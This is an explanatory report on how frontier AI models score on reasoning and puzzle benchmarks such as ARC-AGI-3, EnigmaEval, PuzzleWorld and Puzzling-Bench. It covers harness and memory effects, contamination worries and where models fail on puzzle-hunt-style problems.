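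People find such tasks easy. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, a person takes about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. Computer programs did poorly on them for years. The foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that 913 teams entered the first public competition in 2020 and that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores stayed near that level until 2024, when the best entry in a new competition reached 53.5%. (A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), gives 55.5%, for the team MindsAI.) At the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the breakthrough for general models by generating long chains of reasoning before answering.

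ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with tasks that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. NVIDIA's team won that year's competition with a score of 24%, under tight compute limits. Frontier models, which had no such limits, reportedly went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Both figures are unconfirmed, but the foundation wrote in early 2026 that progress on ARC-AGI-2 was further evidence of how well models could now reason.

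The foundation also suspects that training inflated some of the scores on both benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, though not that it included the private test tasks. A developer could also generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them, and the model would then recognise familiar kinds of rule more often than it worked out new ones.

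ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out what each key does, what the guards do on contact and what ends the level. The first level serves as a tutorial, and each later level builds on the earlier ones.

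In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), 64 paid participants described their thinking aloud while they played, and the 144 games they completed took an average of about 950 actions each. They probably used more actions than they needed, because the researchers had asked them to favor detailed commentary over speed.

The score depends on how few actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. A model that matches the baseline on a level gets full credit for it. The formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's action count, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. The test stops a model that reaches five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck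 would score 40%, and one that took twice as many actions to get there would score 10%.

The best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April 2026 edition of the paper. If every game had five levels, a model would score about the same by finishing the first level at human efficiency in four of the 55 test games and completing no other levels.

### One model with two scores

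On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

The first, which the foundation calls the Standard harness, is the same for every company's models. After each move, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of Astra's notes, which were very compact. In a game with parts that grow and shrink, "14+=(59,11)" recorded where to click to lengthen the part with colour number 14.

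With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features that its developer built for it. For Astra, these also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long.

| Date | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The foundation's common set-up at launch | 0.50% |
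| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Only Astra's 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, because the other models in the table did not have the Provider Adapter's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own first story, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On a common harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than 92.

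Memory made far more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at all six reasoning settings, including "none". The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

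A harness can also raise a score by doing some of the solving. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores from a harness built for particular games reflect the ingenuity of its designers.

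This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are not specific to ARC and which worked on nearly every game in a non-public set. The 62.7% figure is the right one for measuring a trend over time, but 99.9% is more relevant to forecasting what an AI team could do in a contest, because the team would be free to use the best memory features available. Only the higher figure passes 90%, so the choice also determines whether ARC-AGI-3 counts as saturated by September 2026.

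The way a game is presented can also affect whether a model works out its rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.40% on the private games at launch, cleared every level of all five. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the text versions could not keep exactly the same rules, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the result suggests that part of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from difficulty handling grids rather than inferring rules. The foundation had argued that the format was not the obstacle, since models with the right harness could solve some games through the same interface.

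TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) described OpenAI's newest model as the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain over September of a tenth of a point if the model used the Provider Adapter, or more than 37 points if it used the Standard harness. The score does not belong in either series until the foundation publishes the test conditions.

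### Ordinary people as the yardstick

The foundation designs its benchmarks to be "easy for humans, hard for AI," in the words of its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-3, it paid 486 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that at least two of the ten people solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all.

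The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, excluding those who gave up. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

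The comparison counts only actions, not time or cost. A model can reason for any length of time between actions, but the people had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

More importantly for a forecast about elite contests, the testers weren't selected for their skill at puzzles. The foundation also recorded the fewest actions any tester needed on each level. That would be a harder standard than the median, but it is still only the best result from about ten ordinary people. The IOL draws most of its contestants from national olympiads, so Claude's fourth place there is better evidence of how models compare with strong human solvers than Astra's 99.9%, even though three students beat Claude.

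## How well do models solve puzzle-hunt puzzles?

Claude Opus 4.8 did well enough on the 2026 linguistics olympiad problems for fourth place, but it solved fewer than a quarter of the puzzles in EnigmaEval, a benchmark of puzzles from past hunts. The best model on the benchmark's leaderboard in October 2026, Claude Fable 5, solved 39.28%. Solvers of hunt puzzles often have to work out what they are looking for, whereas linguistics contestants know they are looking for rules.

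Models have improved quickly since early 2025, when the best one solved about one puzzle in eighteen. However, most of the test puzzles come from fairly accessible events. There is little evidence about how well models solve the kind of puzzle used in the MIT Mystery Hunt, and much of it is old.

### What EnigmaEval contains

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, created *EnigmaEval* with the Center for AI Safety and MIT, according to Epoch AI. The 2025 edition lists 1,184 puzzles from eight sources, with 949 in a normal split and 235 in a hard one.

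| Split | Source | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Puzzled Pint | Monthly event for beginners in pubs and restaurants |
| Normal | CS50x Puzzle Day | Annual set for small teams of beginners |
| Normal | Puzzle Potluck | Public hunt, more competitive than Puzzled Pint |
| Normal | Cryptic Crosswords | Mark Halpin's crosswords with unusual grids and mechanics |
| Normal | CRUMS | Short hunt from 2020 |
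| Hard | MIT Mystery Hunt | Selected puzzles from several hunts |
| Hard | Labor Day Extravaganza | Mark Halpin's annual online hunt for experienced solvers |
| Hard | Grandmaster Puzzles | Small collection of hunt-style puzzles from a blog |

The two splits differ greatly in difficulty. A Puzzled Pint evening has about seven puzzles, including a metapuzzle, and Scale AI expects a team of inexperienced solvers to finish them in under two hours while eating, drinking and chatting. A hard puzzle takes at least five complex steps and offers few ways to check intermediate results, so an error like MPNEY, which is obvious in "Short Change", might go unnoticed for three more steps.

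Scale AI left out puzzles with audio, video or interactive elements because models could not yet handle them well. It also left out most metapuzzles and any puzzle that had neither a Creative Commons license nor its author's consent. The 77 metapuzzles it kept can be solved from the title and the feeder answers alone, and the model receives the correct feeder answers. This tests whether a model can combine answers, but the task is easier than in a real hunt, where a team may start the metapuzzle without several of the feeder answers.

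Each puzzle comes both as the original PDF or web page and as a manual transcription that preserves the layout and images but omits anything that identified the source. If a model fails on the original but solves the transcription, it probably had trouble reading the page.

The model must write out its solution and give a final answer, which a program compares with the correct one. The score is pass@1, meaning the model gets one attempt, so the benchmark is stricter than a hunt, where solvers can test an answer they are unsure of. A member of Irpan's team solved the 2026 Mystery Hunt puzzle "Keep Going" by guessing STOP. Wrong guesses on other puzzles made the team wait, sometimes for ten minutes or more, before it could try again.

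### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The latest results are on Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard. Together with the earlier edition, it gives three best scores over time.

| Date | Best score | Number of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5.65% (OpenAI's o1) | 1,184 |
| July 2025 | 13.09% | 1,184 |
| October 2026 | 39.28% (Claude Fable 5) | 1,161 |

In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 37.12% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was third with 36.78%. Each of these scores has a 95% confidence interval of almost three points either way, so the order of the top three could easily change on another set of similar puzzles. The next two models scored much lower, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 25.41% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 23.51%.

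The 2026 scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Scale Labs dropped 23 puzzles when it released the dataset publicly, but the effect is small. The July 2025 leader scored 13.09%, or 155 correct answers out of 1,184. On the smaller set, it would have scored between 11.4% (if it had solved all 23 dropped puzzles) and 13.4% (if it had solved none). From either baseline, the best score roughly tripled in 15 months.

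Much of that rise may have come in the first eight months. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already existed in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation published its ARC-AGI-3 score. The later Claude Fable 5 scored only 2.5 points higher on EnigmaEval, which is within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, is not among the leaderboard's top five. If Scale Labs has not tested it, the leaderboard's best score could be well below what the newest models can do.

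### The missing scores on the hard puzzles

In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that frontier models "still score near zero" on EnigmaEval's hard split. If that is right, nearly all of the rise to 39% came from the normal puzzles, and models had made almost no progress on the puzzles most like the Mystery Hunt's. But Epoch AI gave no figures for the hard split, and it charts only the combined score, using data from Scale's leaderboard.

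The only published results by split found for this report cover models released up to February 2025. Scale AI ran 12 of these models three times each. The best, o1, solved 7.05% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above zero on the hard split. Its average of 0.14% matches solving one puzzle in one of its three runs, so the 12 models apparently got one right in 8,460 attempts at hard puzzles.

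Those results justify "near zero" for early 2025. They are not evidence about Claude Fable 5, and neither is the introduction to the current leaderboard. It still describes the best models as failing entirely on the harder puzzles, but Scale used the same sentence in 2025, when the top score was a third as high.

The combined score doesn't show whether models can solve hard puzzles either. Claude Fable 5's 39.28% corresponds to 456 correct answers out of 1,161. If all 456 were normal puzzles, it solved nearly half of the normal split. If 40 of them were hard puzzles, it solved roughly one in six of the hard split and about 44% of the normal one. Both cases are plausible, and they would support very different forecasts for the Mystery Hunt. In the first, models can't yet solve such puzzles at all, while in the second they have gone from solving almost none to one in six in about 18 months.

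A model that solved every normal puzzle in EnigmaEval's original set but none of the hard ones would score 80%. To reach 90%, the threshold for saturation, it would also have to solve at least 117 of the 235 hard puzzles, or about half.

### What the open release changes

Until July 2026, the puzzles and solutions in EnigmaEval were private and available only by request from Scale AI. Scale also allowed a model on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encountered the prompts. A developer that had seen the prompts could keep them and train its next model on them. Even so, according to Epoch AI, Scale tested most models after the benchmark came out and marked their results with a contamination warning.

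These measures offered incomplete protection because Scale AI had collected the puzzles from public websites. A model could have been trained on a Puzzled Pint puzzle and its solution even if its developer never had access to EnigmaEval.

On 23 July 2026, Scale Labs published the complete dataset. This makes contamination much more likely, since anyone can now download over a thousand puzzles with their answers, and developers might unintentionally train on copies that spread to other sites. The three leading models all came out before the release, so it can't explain their scores, but it could explain part of a future model's score. If a model released in 2027 scores 60%, it will be hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better solving and how much from memory.

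The open release also lets outside researchers run current models on the puzzles and publish the missing scores for the hard split.

### How PuzzleWorld measures partial progress

EnigmaEval scores a model whose answer is wrong by one letter the same as a model that made no progress. PuzzleWorld, the benchmark of 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, also measures how far each model got. For each puzzle, Li and colleagues had people turn the official solution into a list of steps. The average puzzle has 5.4 steps, and hard ones have up to 30.

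"Short Change" might have four steps: notice that each line is one item short, name the missing items, take their initials, and read MONEY. A model that named all five items but did not take their initials would score 50% for steps and nothing for the answer. In an example from the paper, the solver answers some clues, writes the answers into a circular diagram and reads off letters to get ROLL WITH IT. A model gets the first two of the seven steps right, goes wrong on the third and answers GET TO THE BOTTOM OF IT.

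A language model marks each attempt by checking which steps of the official solution it includes. The score depends on the latest step reached, so a solver who skips a step with a good guess doesn't lose credit, as in a real hunt. To see how much the marking depends on wording, Li and colleagues had another model paraphrase o3's solutions to a tenth of the puzzles, then marked them again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 and differed by 6.6 percentage points on average. Differences of a few points on a single puzzle therefore mean little, although many of these errors should cancel out over 667 puzzles.

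Li and colleagues gave the models tips adapted from EnigmaEval's instructions. These included things an experienced hunter would already know, such as that a phrase like "in the dark" often points to braille and that a jumble of letters probably needs reordering.

| Solver | Correct answers | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.83% | 22.09% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.50% | 24.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.65% | 31.61% |
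| o3 | 14.22% | 39.81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.00% | 39.99% |
| Human novices | 13.89% | 23.10% |
| Human enthusiasts | 44.44% | 51.70% |

Gemini 3 Pro and o3 completed almost the same share of steps, but Gemini 3 Pro got more answers right. Its advantage seems to have been in finishing puzzles rather than starting them. Enthusiasts were even better at finishing. Their step and answer scores are only seven points apart, compared with 22 for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that a person who finds the right approach usually solves the puzzle. Part of the difference could also come from people writing out less of their reasoning than models do, which would give the marker less to match against the official steps.

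### How good were the human solvers?

Li and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro as matching novices, but the human scores come from a small sample. They recruited nine novices and nine enthusiasts of high-school and college age and gave them about 5% of the puzzles, or roughly 33. The human percentages would fit 5 correct answers out of 36 attempts for the novices and 16 out of 36 for the enthusiasts. Two more correct answers would have put the novices at 19%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

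Each human solver had up to an hour per puzzle and had to write out detailed reasoning. Puzzled Pint designs these puzzles for teams, and teams of beginners normally finish a whole set in an evening. Teammates can pool their knowledge and talk each other out of bad ideas. The novices' 13.89% is therefore probably well below what an ordinary team would score.

The paper also assumes that experts score 100% on every measure, which is reasonable for the top teams at an event for beginners. PuzzleWorld therefore has no measured score for strong solvers, and a model that scored 45% would match only the enthusiasts.

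The model scores are also out of date. The paper appeared at a conference in 2026, but the newest model in it is Gemini 3 Pro, and Scale Labs has since recorded much higher scores for newer models on EnigmaEval. EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld both include Puzzled Pint puzzles, so they are not independent evidence. If models still solve hardly any of EnigmaEval's hard puzzles, the best models must solve nearly half of the normal ones, which would be close to the enthusiasts' 44%. But EnigmaEval's normal split also includes puzzles from four other sources, and nobody appears to have published a PuzzleWorld score for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

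### Where models got stuck

Li and colleagues looked most closely at o3. On most puzzles it scored zero for steps because it never found even the first one. It solved 14% of the puzzles, but its average score for steps was about 40%, so it must have completed at least 70% of the steps, on average, in the puzzles that it started but didn't solve. Many of its failures were therefore either at the very beginning or close to the end.

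The failures at the beginning often came from settling on an idea too early. One puzzle used musical notes to encode a message in a mixture of binary, Morse code and flag signals. The model recognised the Morse code, treated the whole puzzle as Morse and kept going even when the results made no sense. The same mistake in "Short Change" would be to decide that the word counts spelled a tune and never go back to read the lines.

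Other failures came from the layout. In a puzzle with four interlocking loops, o3 solved the word clues but could not describe the loops accurately in text, so it combined the words incorrectly. In a grid puzzle, it solved the clues but failed to trace the path through the grid. Li and colleagues examined 30 puzzles that o3 got wrong and found that in 16 of them, the step that caused the failure needed spatial reasoning or something like sketching.

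The scores by type of puzzle fit this explanation. o3 solved 15.16% of puzzles with text but only 8.96% of those with pictures or other free-form visuals, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 20.30% and 14.71%, though a puzzle can belong to more than one type. Enthusiasts did equally well on both. Reading the text was not the models' main difficulty. When Li and colleagues gave o3 a full transcription of a sample of text-only puzzles, its scores did not change significantly, although the transcription helped it finish a few of them. In one of these, when o3 worked from the image, it solved all the clues but lost track of the italicised words it needed for the extraction, and made up an answer that loosely fitted the introduction.

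o3 solved 18.46% of the puzzles that Puzzled Pint's editors rated easy, but only about half that share (9.64%) of those they rated hard. It completed nearly the same share of steps in both groups, at 40.58% for easy puzzles and 39.71% for hard ones.

These findings all concern a model from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models can keep track of complicated grids much better, at least when they can retain their reasoning. It is unclear whether they also abandon bad ideas more readily in a hunt puzzle, because an ARC-AGI-3 game responds to every move, while a printed puzzle gives no feedback until the solver submits an answer.

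### Training on worked solutions

Li and colleagues also used the annotated steps to train a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3. They trained it on the worked solutions to 80% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 20%. The share of steps it completed rose from 4.78% to 11.00%, but the share of puzzles it answered correctly stayed at 0.76%, about one puzzle in the test set.

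Training on the answers alone made the model worse. It completed only 2.96% of the steps and solved no puzzles. This makes sense because the answer MONEY teaches a model little about solving the puzzle "Short Change" unless the model also learns where the letters came from, and the next puzzle will have a different answer.

The researchers also tested whether the training helped with other tasks. Accuracy on rebus puzzles, which use pictures and the arrangement of letters to represent words or phrases, rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. It also rose from 32.40% to 39.11% on general questions about images, but fell by about three or four percentage points on both textbook-based questions and mathematical word problems.

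The result shows that a model can learn to take more of the right steps without solving any more puzzles. If a puzzle has five steps and a solver has an independent 60% chance of getting each one right, it would finish only about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would finish about 59% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows why small improvements may have no visible effect on a weak model and a large effect on a strong one. The result comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that training on solutions can't help a frontier model.

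### Trials on the 2026 Mystery Hunt

PuzzleWorld contains no Mystery Hunt puzzles. Li and colleagues considered adding some, but they would have needed permission from individual authors, and many of the puzzles use video, custom websites or physical objects. The puzzles are also meant to challenge top teams and often take several people to solve, so the researchers expected models to do too badly for the scores to be informative.

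Two informal trials suggest that this last reason is out of date, at least for some puzzles. In a post about the 2026 Mystery Hunt, Irpan reports that people on Manifold, a prediction-market site, gave AI models a few text-only puzzles after the hunt. GPT-5.2 Pro solved "Imaginary Factorizations" in 41 minutes and "Six Shifts" in 16, apparently without worked examples. Irpan estimates that this cost about $20. The puzzles were new, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

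The first result is more impressive. Irpan hunted with 32 experienced solvers who finished 11th. They managed the first step of "Imaginary Factorizations" but never noticed that they had to divide a number by 100 and round it down. They eventually backsolved the puzzle, working out its answer from the metapuzzle rather than the puzzle itself. Irpan thinks the model could have given his team a direct solution they had missed.

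The person who ran the "Six Shifts" trial gave the model five letters. One round of the hunt began with every letter in its puzzles blacked out, and each solved puzzle revealed one letter throughout the round. If "Six Shifts" belonged to that round, a team would have had to solve five other puzzles to get those letters. The trial would then be a fair test of the puzzle as a team might see it partway through, but the model would still have relied on other people's solutions.

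These trials show that a model available in January 2026 could solve at least two real Mystery Hunt puzzles, but not how often it would succeed. The winning team solved about 230 puzzles, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), so two are less than 1% of the hunt. Irpan doesn't say how many other puzzles people tried without success. The model's success rate would be 50% if they tried four puzzles in total, but only 10% if they tried twenty.

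The two puzzles were also not a random sample. Irpan describes both as close to mathematics and coding, the subjects in which models had already done best in olympiads. The same hunt had a puzzle that required solvers to taste hot sauces, which a language model cannot do. Even a 50% success rate on text puzzles about numbers would be weak evidence of how well models would do on the rest of the hunt.

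Irpan's team used language models during the event, mostly when a Google search had failed, and he believes the effect on their solving time was small but not zero. In one case, he could not identify a chart about US presidents, so he gave it to Gemini 3, which identified it. That allowed the team to make progress on two related clues. This example shows a model helping with an image, but only by answering a narrow question that people had already picked out.

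A systematic trial would give a model every puzzle it could reasonably receive as text, images or files, limit its guesses, block access to published solutions, and report failures as well as successes. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since 230 puzzles at $20 each would come to $4,600. As of October 2026, a limited search had found no such trial on a 2026 hunt, though it could have missed one.

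## Which short puzzles still defeat the best models, and why?

GPT-5.2 Pro solved two puzzles from the 2026 Mystery Hunt, but there is no count of the ones it failed. Failures are easier to study in collections of short puzzles, because hobbyists have written thousands and a model can attempt hundreds in a day. Results vary greatly by puzzle type. AI systems now solve standard cryptic crosswords faster and more accurately than the best humans, but the best model tested on Puzzling Stack Exchange puzzles still fails about a quarter.

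A model can fail a short puzzle by misreading it, missing the idea behind it, or making a mistake after finding the idea. In "Short Change", it might overlook a word in one of the lists, miss that each list lacks one item, or name pink rather than orange as a missing item and get MPNEY instead of MONEY. Better vision would prevent the first mistake and careful checking would prevent the last, but neither would help a model find the idea.

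### From a hobbyists' website to a test

Sharma and colleagues built Puzzling-Bench from a copy of Puzzling Stack Exchange containing 30,526 questions from May 2014 to June 2026. They removed 2,694 that moderators had closed, 4,054 whose askers had never accepted an answer, and one whose accepted answer was missing. Of the remaining 23,777, a third have an image in the question and a fifth include hints from the asker.

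They then had to find the answer within each accepted reply. People on the site usually hide solutions behind spoiler blocks, so the researchers first tried taking the first block's text. In replies with several blocks, this gave them a step in the reasoning instead of the answer about 10% of the time. In one reply, the first block contained a remark about a cipher, and the solution, TRON, came three blocks later. For the test sets, they therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 copy the final answer from each reply. A person checked 50 of these answers and found 46 correct. Of the other four, two included unnecessary explanation, and the checker could not verify the other two.

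Claude Opus 4.8 also judges the answers that don't match the reference exactly, given the puzzle and the full accepted reply. A model gets no credit for offering several answers or for solving only some parts of a puzzle.

Each score depends so heavily on the judge that a biased judge could change the ranking. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also judge the same answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 95–97% of verdicts, no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points, and no judge clearly favoured its own company's models. The check can't detect mistakes in the accepted answers, which would mislead all three judges.

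### What the nine models solved

The main test set has 255 text-only puzzles with short answers. The researchers drew 200 at random and added all 56 suitable puzzles from May and June 2026, one of which was already in the random sample.

| Model | All 255 puzzles | Riddles (89) | "Enigmatic" puzzles (32) | From 2020 or earlier (163) | From May–June 2026 (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8% | 84.3% | 55.2% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
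| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1% | 67.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 63.6% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7% | 66.3% | 35.0% | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 66.3% | 40.6% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8% | 53.5% | 21.4% | 54.9% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8% | 50.6% | 21.9% | 49.7% | 33.9% |
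| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.6% | 19.6% |

"Enigmatic" is the site's tag for puzzles that leave the solver to work out what to do, which makes them the closest to hunt puzzles. Among the 12 most common tags, it was one of the two hardest for every model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 29 points lower on these puzzles than on riddles, though the sample is small. Logic puzzles, which state their rules, were among the easiest for the Claude models. Opus 4.8 solved 94% of those it completed, although the test set has only 20 logic puzzles.

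The models had no tools, so they could not write a program to break a cipher or look up an obscure fact. Most ran at medium reasoning effort, while three older Claude models had no limit on their thinking. Scores might rise with more effort or with tools, although a model with web access could find the published answers instead of solving the puzzles.

Other features of the test may make the scores too high. Each model had ten minutes per puzzle, and the scores exclude puzzles on which it timed out or returned an error. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each timed out on 20 puzzles. When Sharma and colleagues reran some failed attempts, Grok 4.7's score fell by more than four points, because models tend to time out on the puzzles they find hardest. The test set also excludes long questions and answers. Under the same scoring, Opus 4.8 did 11 points worse on 197 puzzles from a wider text-only set than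 on the main set.

There is no human score for comparison. People solved nearly all of the 23,777 puzzles on the site, since the puzzles' own authors wrote the accepted answers to only 298. But any of thousands of visitors might have solved a given puzzle, with as much time as they wanted, so an expert working alone could score well above or well below 75%.

### Why did newer puzzles score lower?

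Every model did worse on the puzzles from May and June 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. The models may have trained on the older solutions, which have had years to spread online, or the new puzzles may be harder, perhaps because their writers have already used the simpler ideas.

Two findings suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Six of the nine models scored higher on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the oldest ones, which have been online the longest. Two of the three largest drops on the new puzzles were for Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may have seen some of those puzzles because their training data runs into June 2026.

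But neither detail shows that the new puzzles are harder. There are only 56 of them, so each model's drop has a standard error of about eight points, and only the three largest drops are more than twice that. Testing people on old and new puzzles under the same conditions could help separate the two explanations, but Sharma and colleagues had no such data. For forecasting performance on unseen puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol's 67% on the new puzzles is a safer guide than its 75% overall, although the 67% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

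### Do the models fail on the same puzzles?

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 often fail on the same puzzles, which limits how much combining them would help. Sharma and colleagues compared failures on the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed without an error or timeout. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 45 of them, and Opus 5.5 also failed 33 of those 45 (73%). Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the full 193, so the two models would have shared only about 13 failures if their failures had been unrelated.

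Even so, 176 of the puzzles (91%) were solved by at least one of the nine models, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone solved 77%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol missed, the most of any model, compared with 12 for the newer and stronger Opus 5.5. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 4.8 brought the total to 176, and the other four models solved no additional puzzles.

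The 91% is an upper limit for these runs, because it assumes somebody picks out the correct answer whenever any model finds it. This is less of a problem in a hunt that checks answers. Irpan's rules, for example, allow 20 guesses, which is enough to try nine different answers. Some of the gain also comes just from having another attempt. When Sharma and colleagues reran the same prompts on GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, each model solved roughly 9 to 13 puzzles it had failed the first time and failed about as many it had solved. Running GPT-6.1 Sol twice might therefore have produced a good part of the gain that came from adding Opus 4.8.

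None of the nine models solved the remaining 17 puzzles. If their failures had been independent, models with these scores would probably have solved every puzzle between them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the unsolved puzzles hide information in their presentation, such as a message in the first letters of a story's sentences, but this fits only some of them. Four are tagged as ciphers or steganography (hiding a message inside another text), and five are tagged as mathematics. Only three are tagged as riddles, compared with 75 of the full set of 193.

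At least one of the 17 puzzles may not be a fair test. It is a riddle about something that is gone before you know it but goes on and on. The accepted answer is a pun on "pi" and "pie", but both GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 answered "time", which fits about as well. Even a perfect solver would score below 100% on a test with a few puzzles like this.

### Misreading the picture

Sharma and colleagues also tested the two best models on 100 puzzles with images. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% with the images and 28.1% without them, while Opus 5.5 solved 54.5% and 31.6%. On the puzzles that each model completed both ways, removing the images lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 35 points and Opus 5.5's by 24. The models must have used information from the images, though the text alone was enough for almost a third of the puzzles. The models are unlikely to have solved those from memory, because GPT-6.1 Sol did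 no worse without images on new puzzles than on old ones.

This test can't measure how often models misread a picture, because that requires giving a model the same puzzle as an image and as text. *CrossWordBench* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models crosswords in both forms, with the image showing the grid and clues. On the larger grids, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking got 49.2% of the words right from text and 38.2% from the image.

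Extended thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with text and hurt it with pictures. Without extended thinking, the model scored 44.6% from text and 41.6% from pictures. Longer reasoning can't recover a square that the model misread at the start, and may add more steps that depend on the mistake. Across the models that worked from images, accuracy in reading the grid correlated strongly with success on the puzzles (r = 0.94), although the stronger models could simply have been better at both.

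These models date from early 2025, and AI vision has improved since. GPT-6.1 Sol's 64.5% on the image puzzles is much higher than o3's score on PuzzleWorld's visual puzzles, but the two sets are too different to compare directly.

### Missing the idea

If a hint helps a model solve a puzzle, the model was probably missing an idea. Forty of the 255 puzzles came with hints, and Sharma and colleagues ran the two best models on those forty with and without the hints. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 55.3% to 44.7% and Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%. Nearly all the loss was on puzzles with two or more blocks of hints.

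This was a net loss of only four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Opus 5.5, and repeated runs can differ by a puzzle or two on a set this small. Even with the hints, both models did much worse on these puzzles than on those without hints, where GPT-6.1 Sol solved 78.5%. Puzzle authors probably add hints usually when nobody is making progress, so these are likely to be the harder puzzles.

Solving a hand-made sudoku variant can depend on a single idea, even when the rules are fully stated. Setters add rules to ordinary sudoku, often leave the grid almost empty, and expect the solver to find a "break-in", the reasoning that leads to the first digit. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 sudoku puzzles, collected with help from the hosts of Cracking the Cryptic, a YouTube channel where experts solve such puzzles on camera. Fifteen of the grids are 4×4, 15 are 6×6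 and 70 are 9×9, and 20 of the 9×9 grids are difficult ordinary sudokus.

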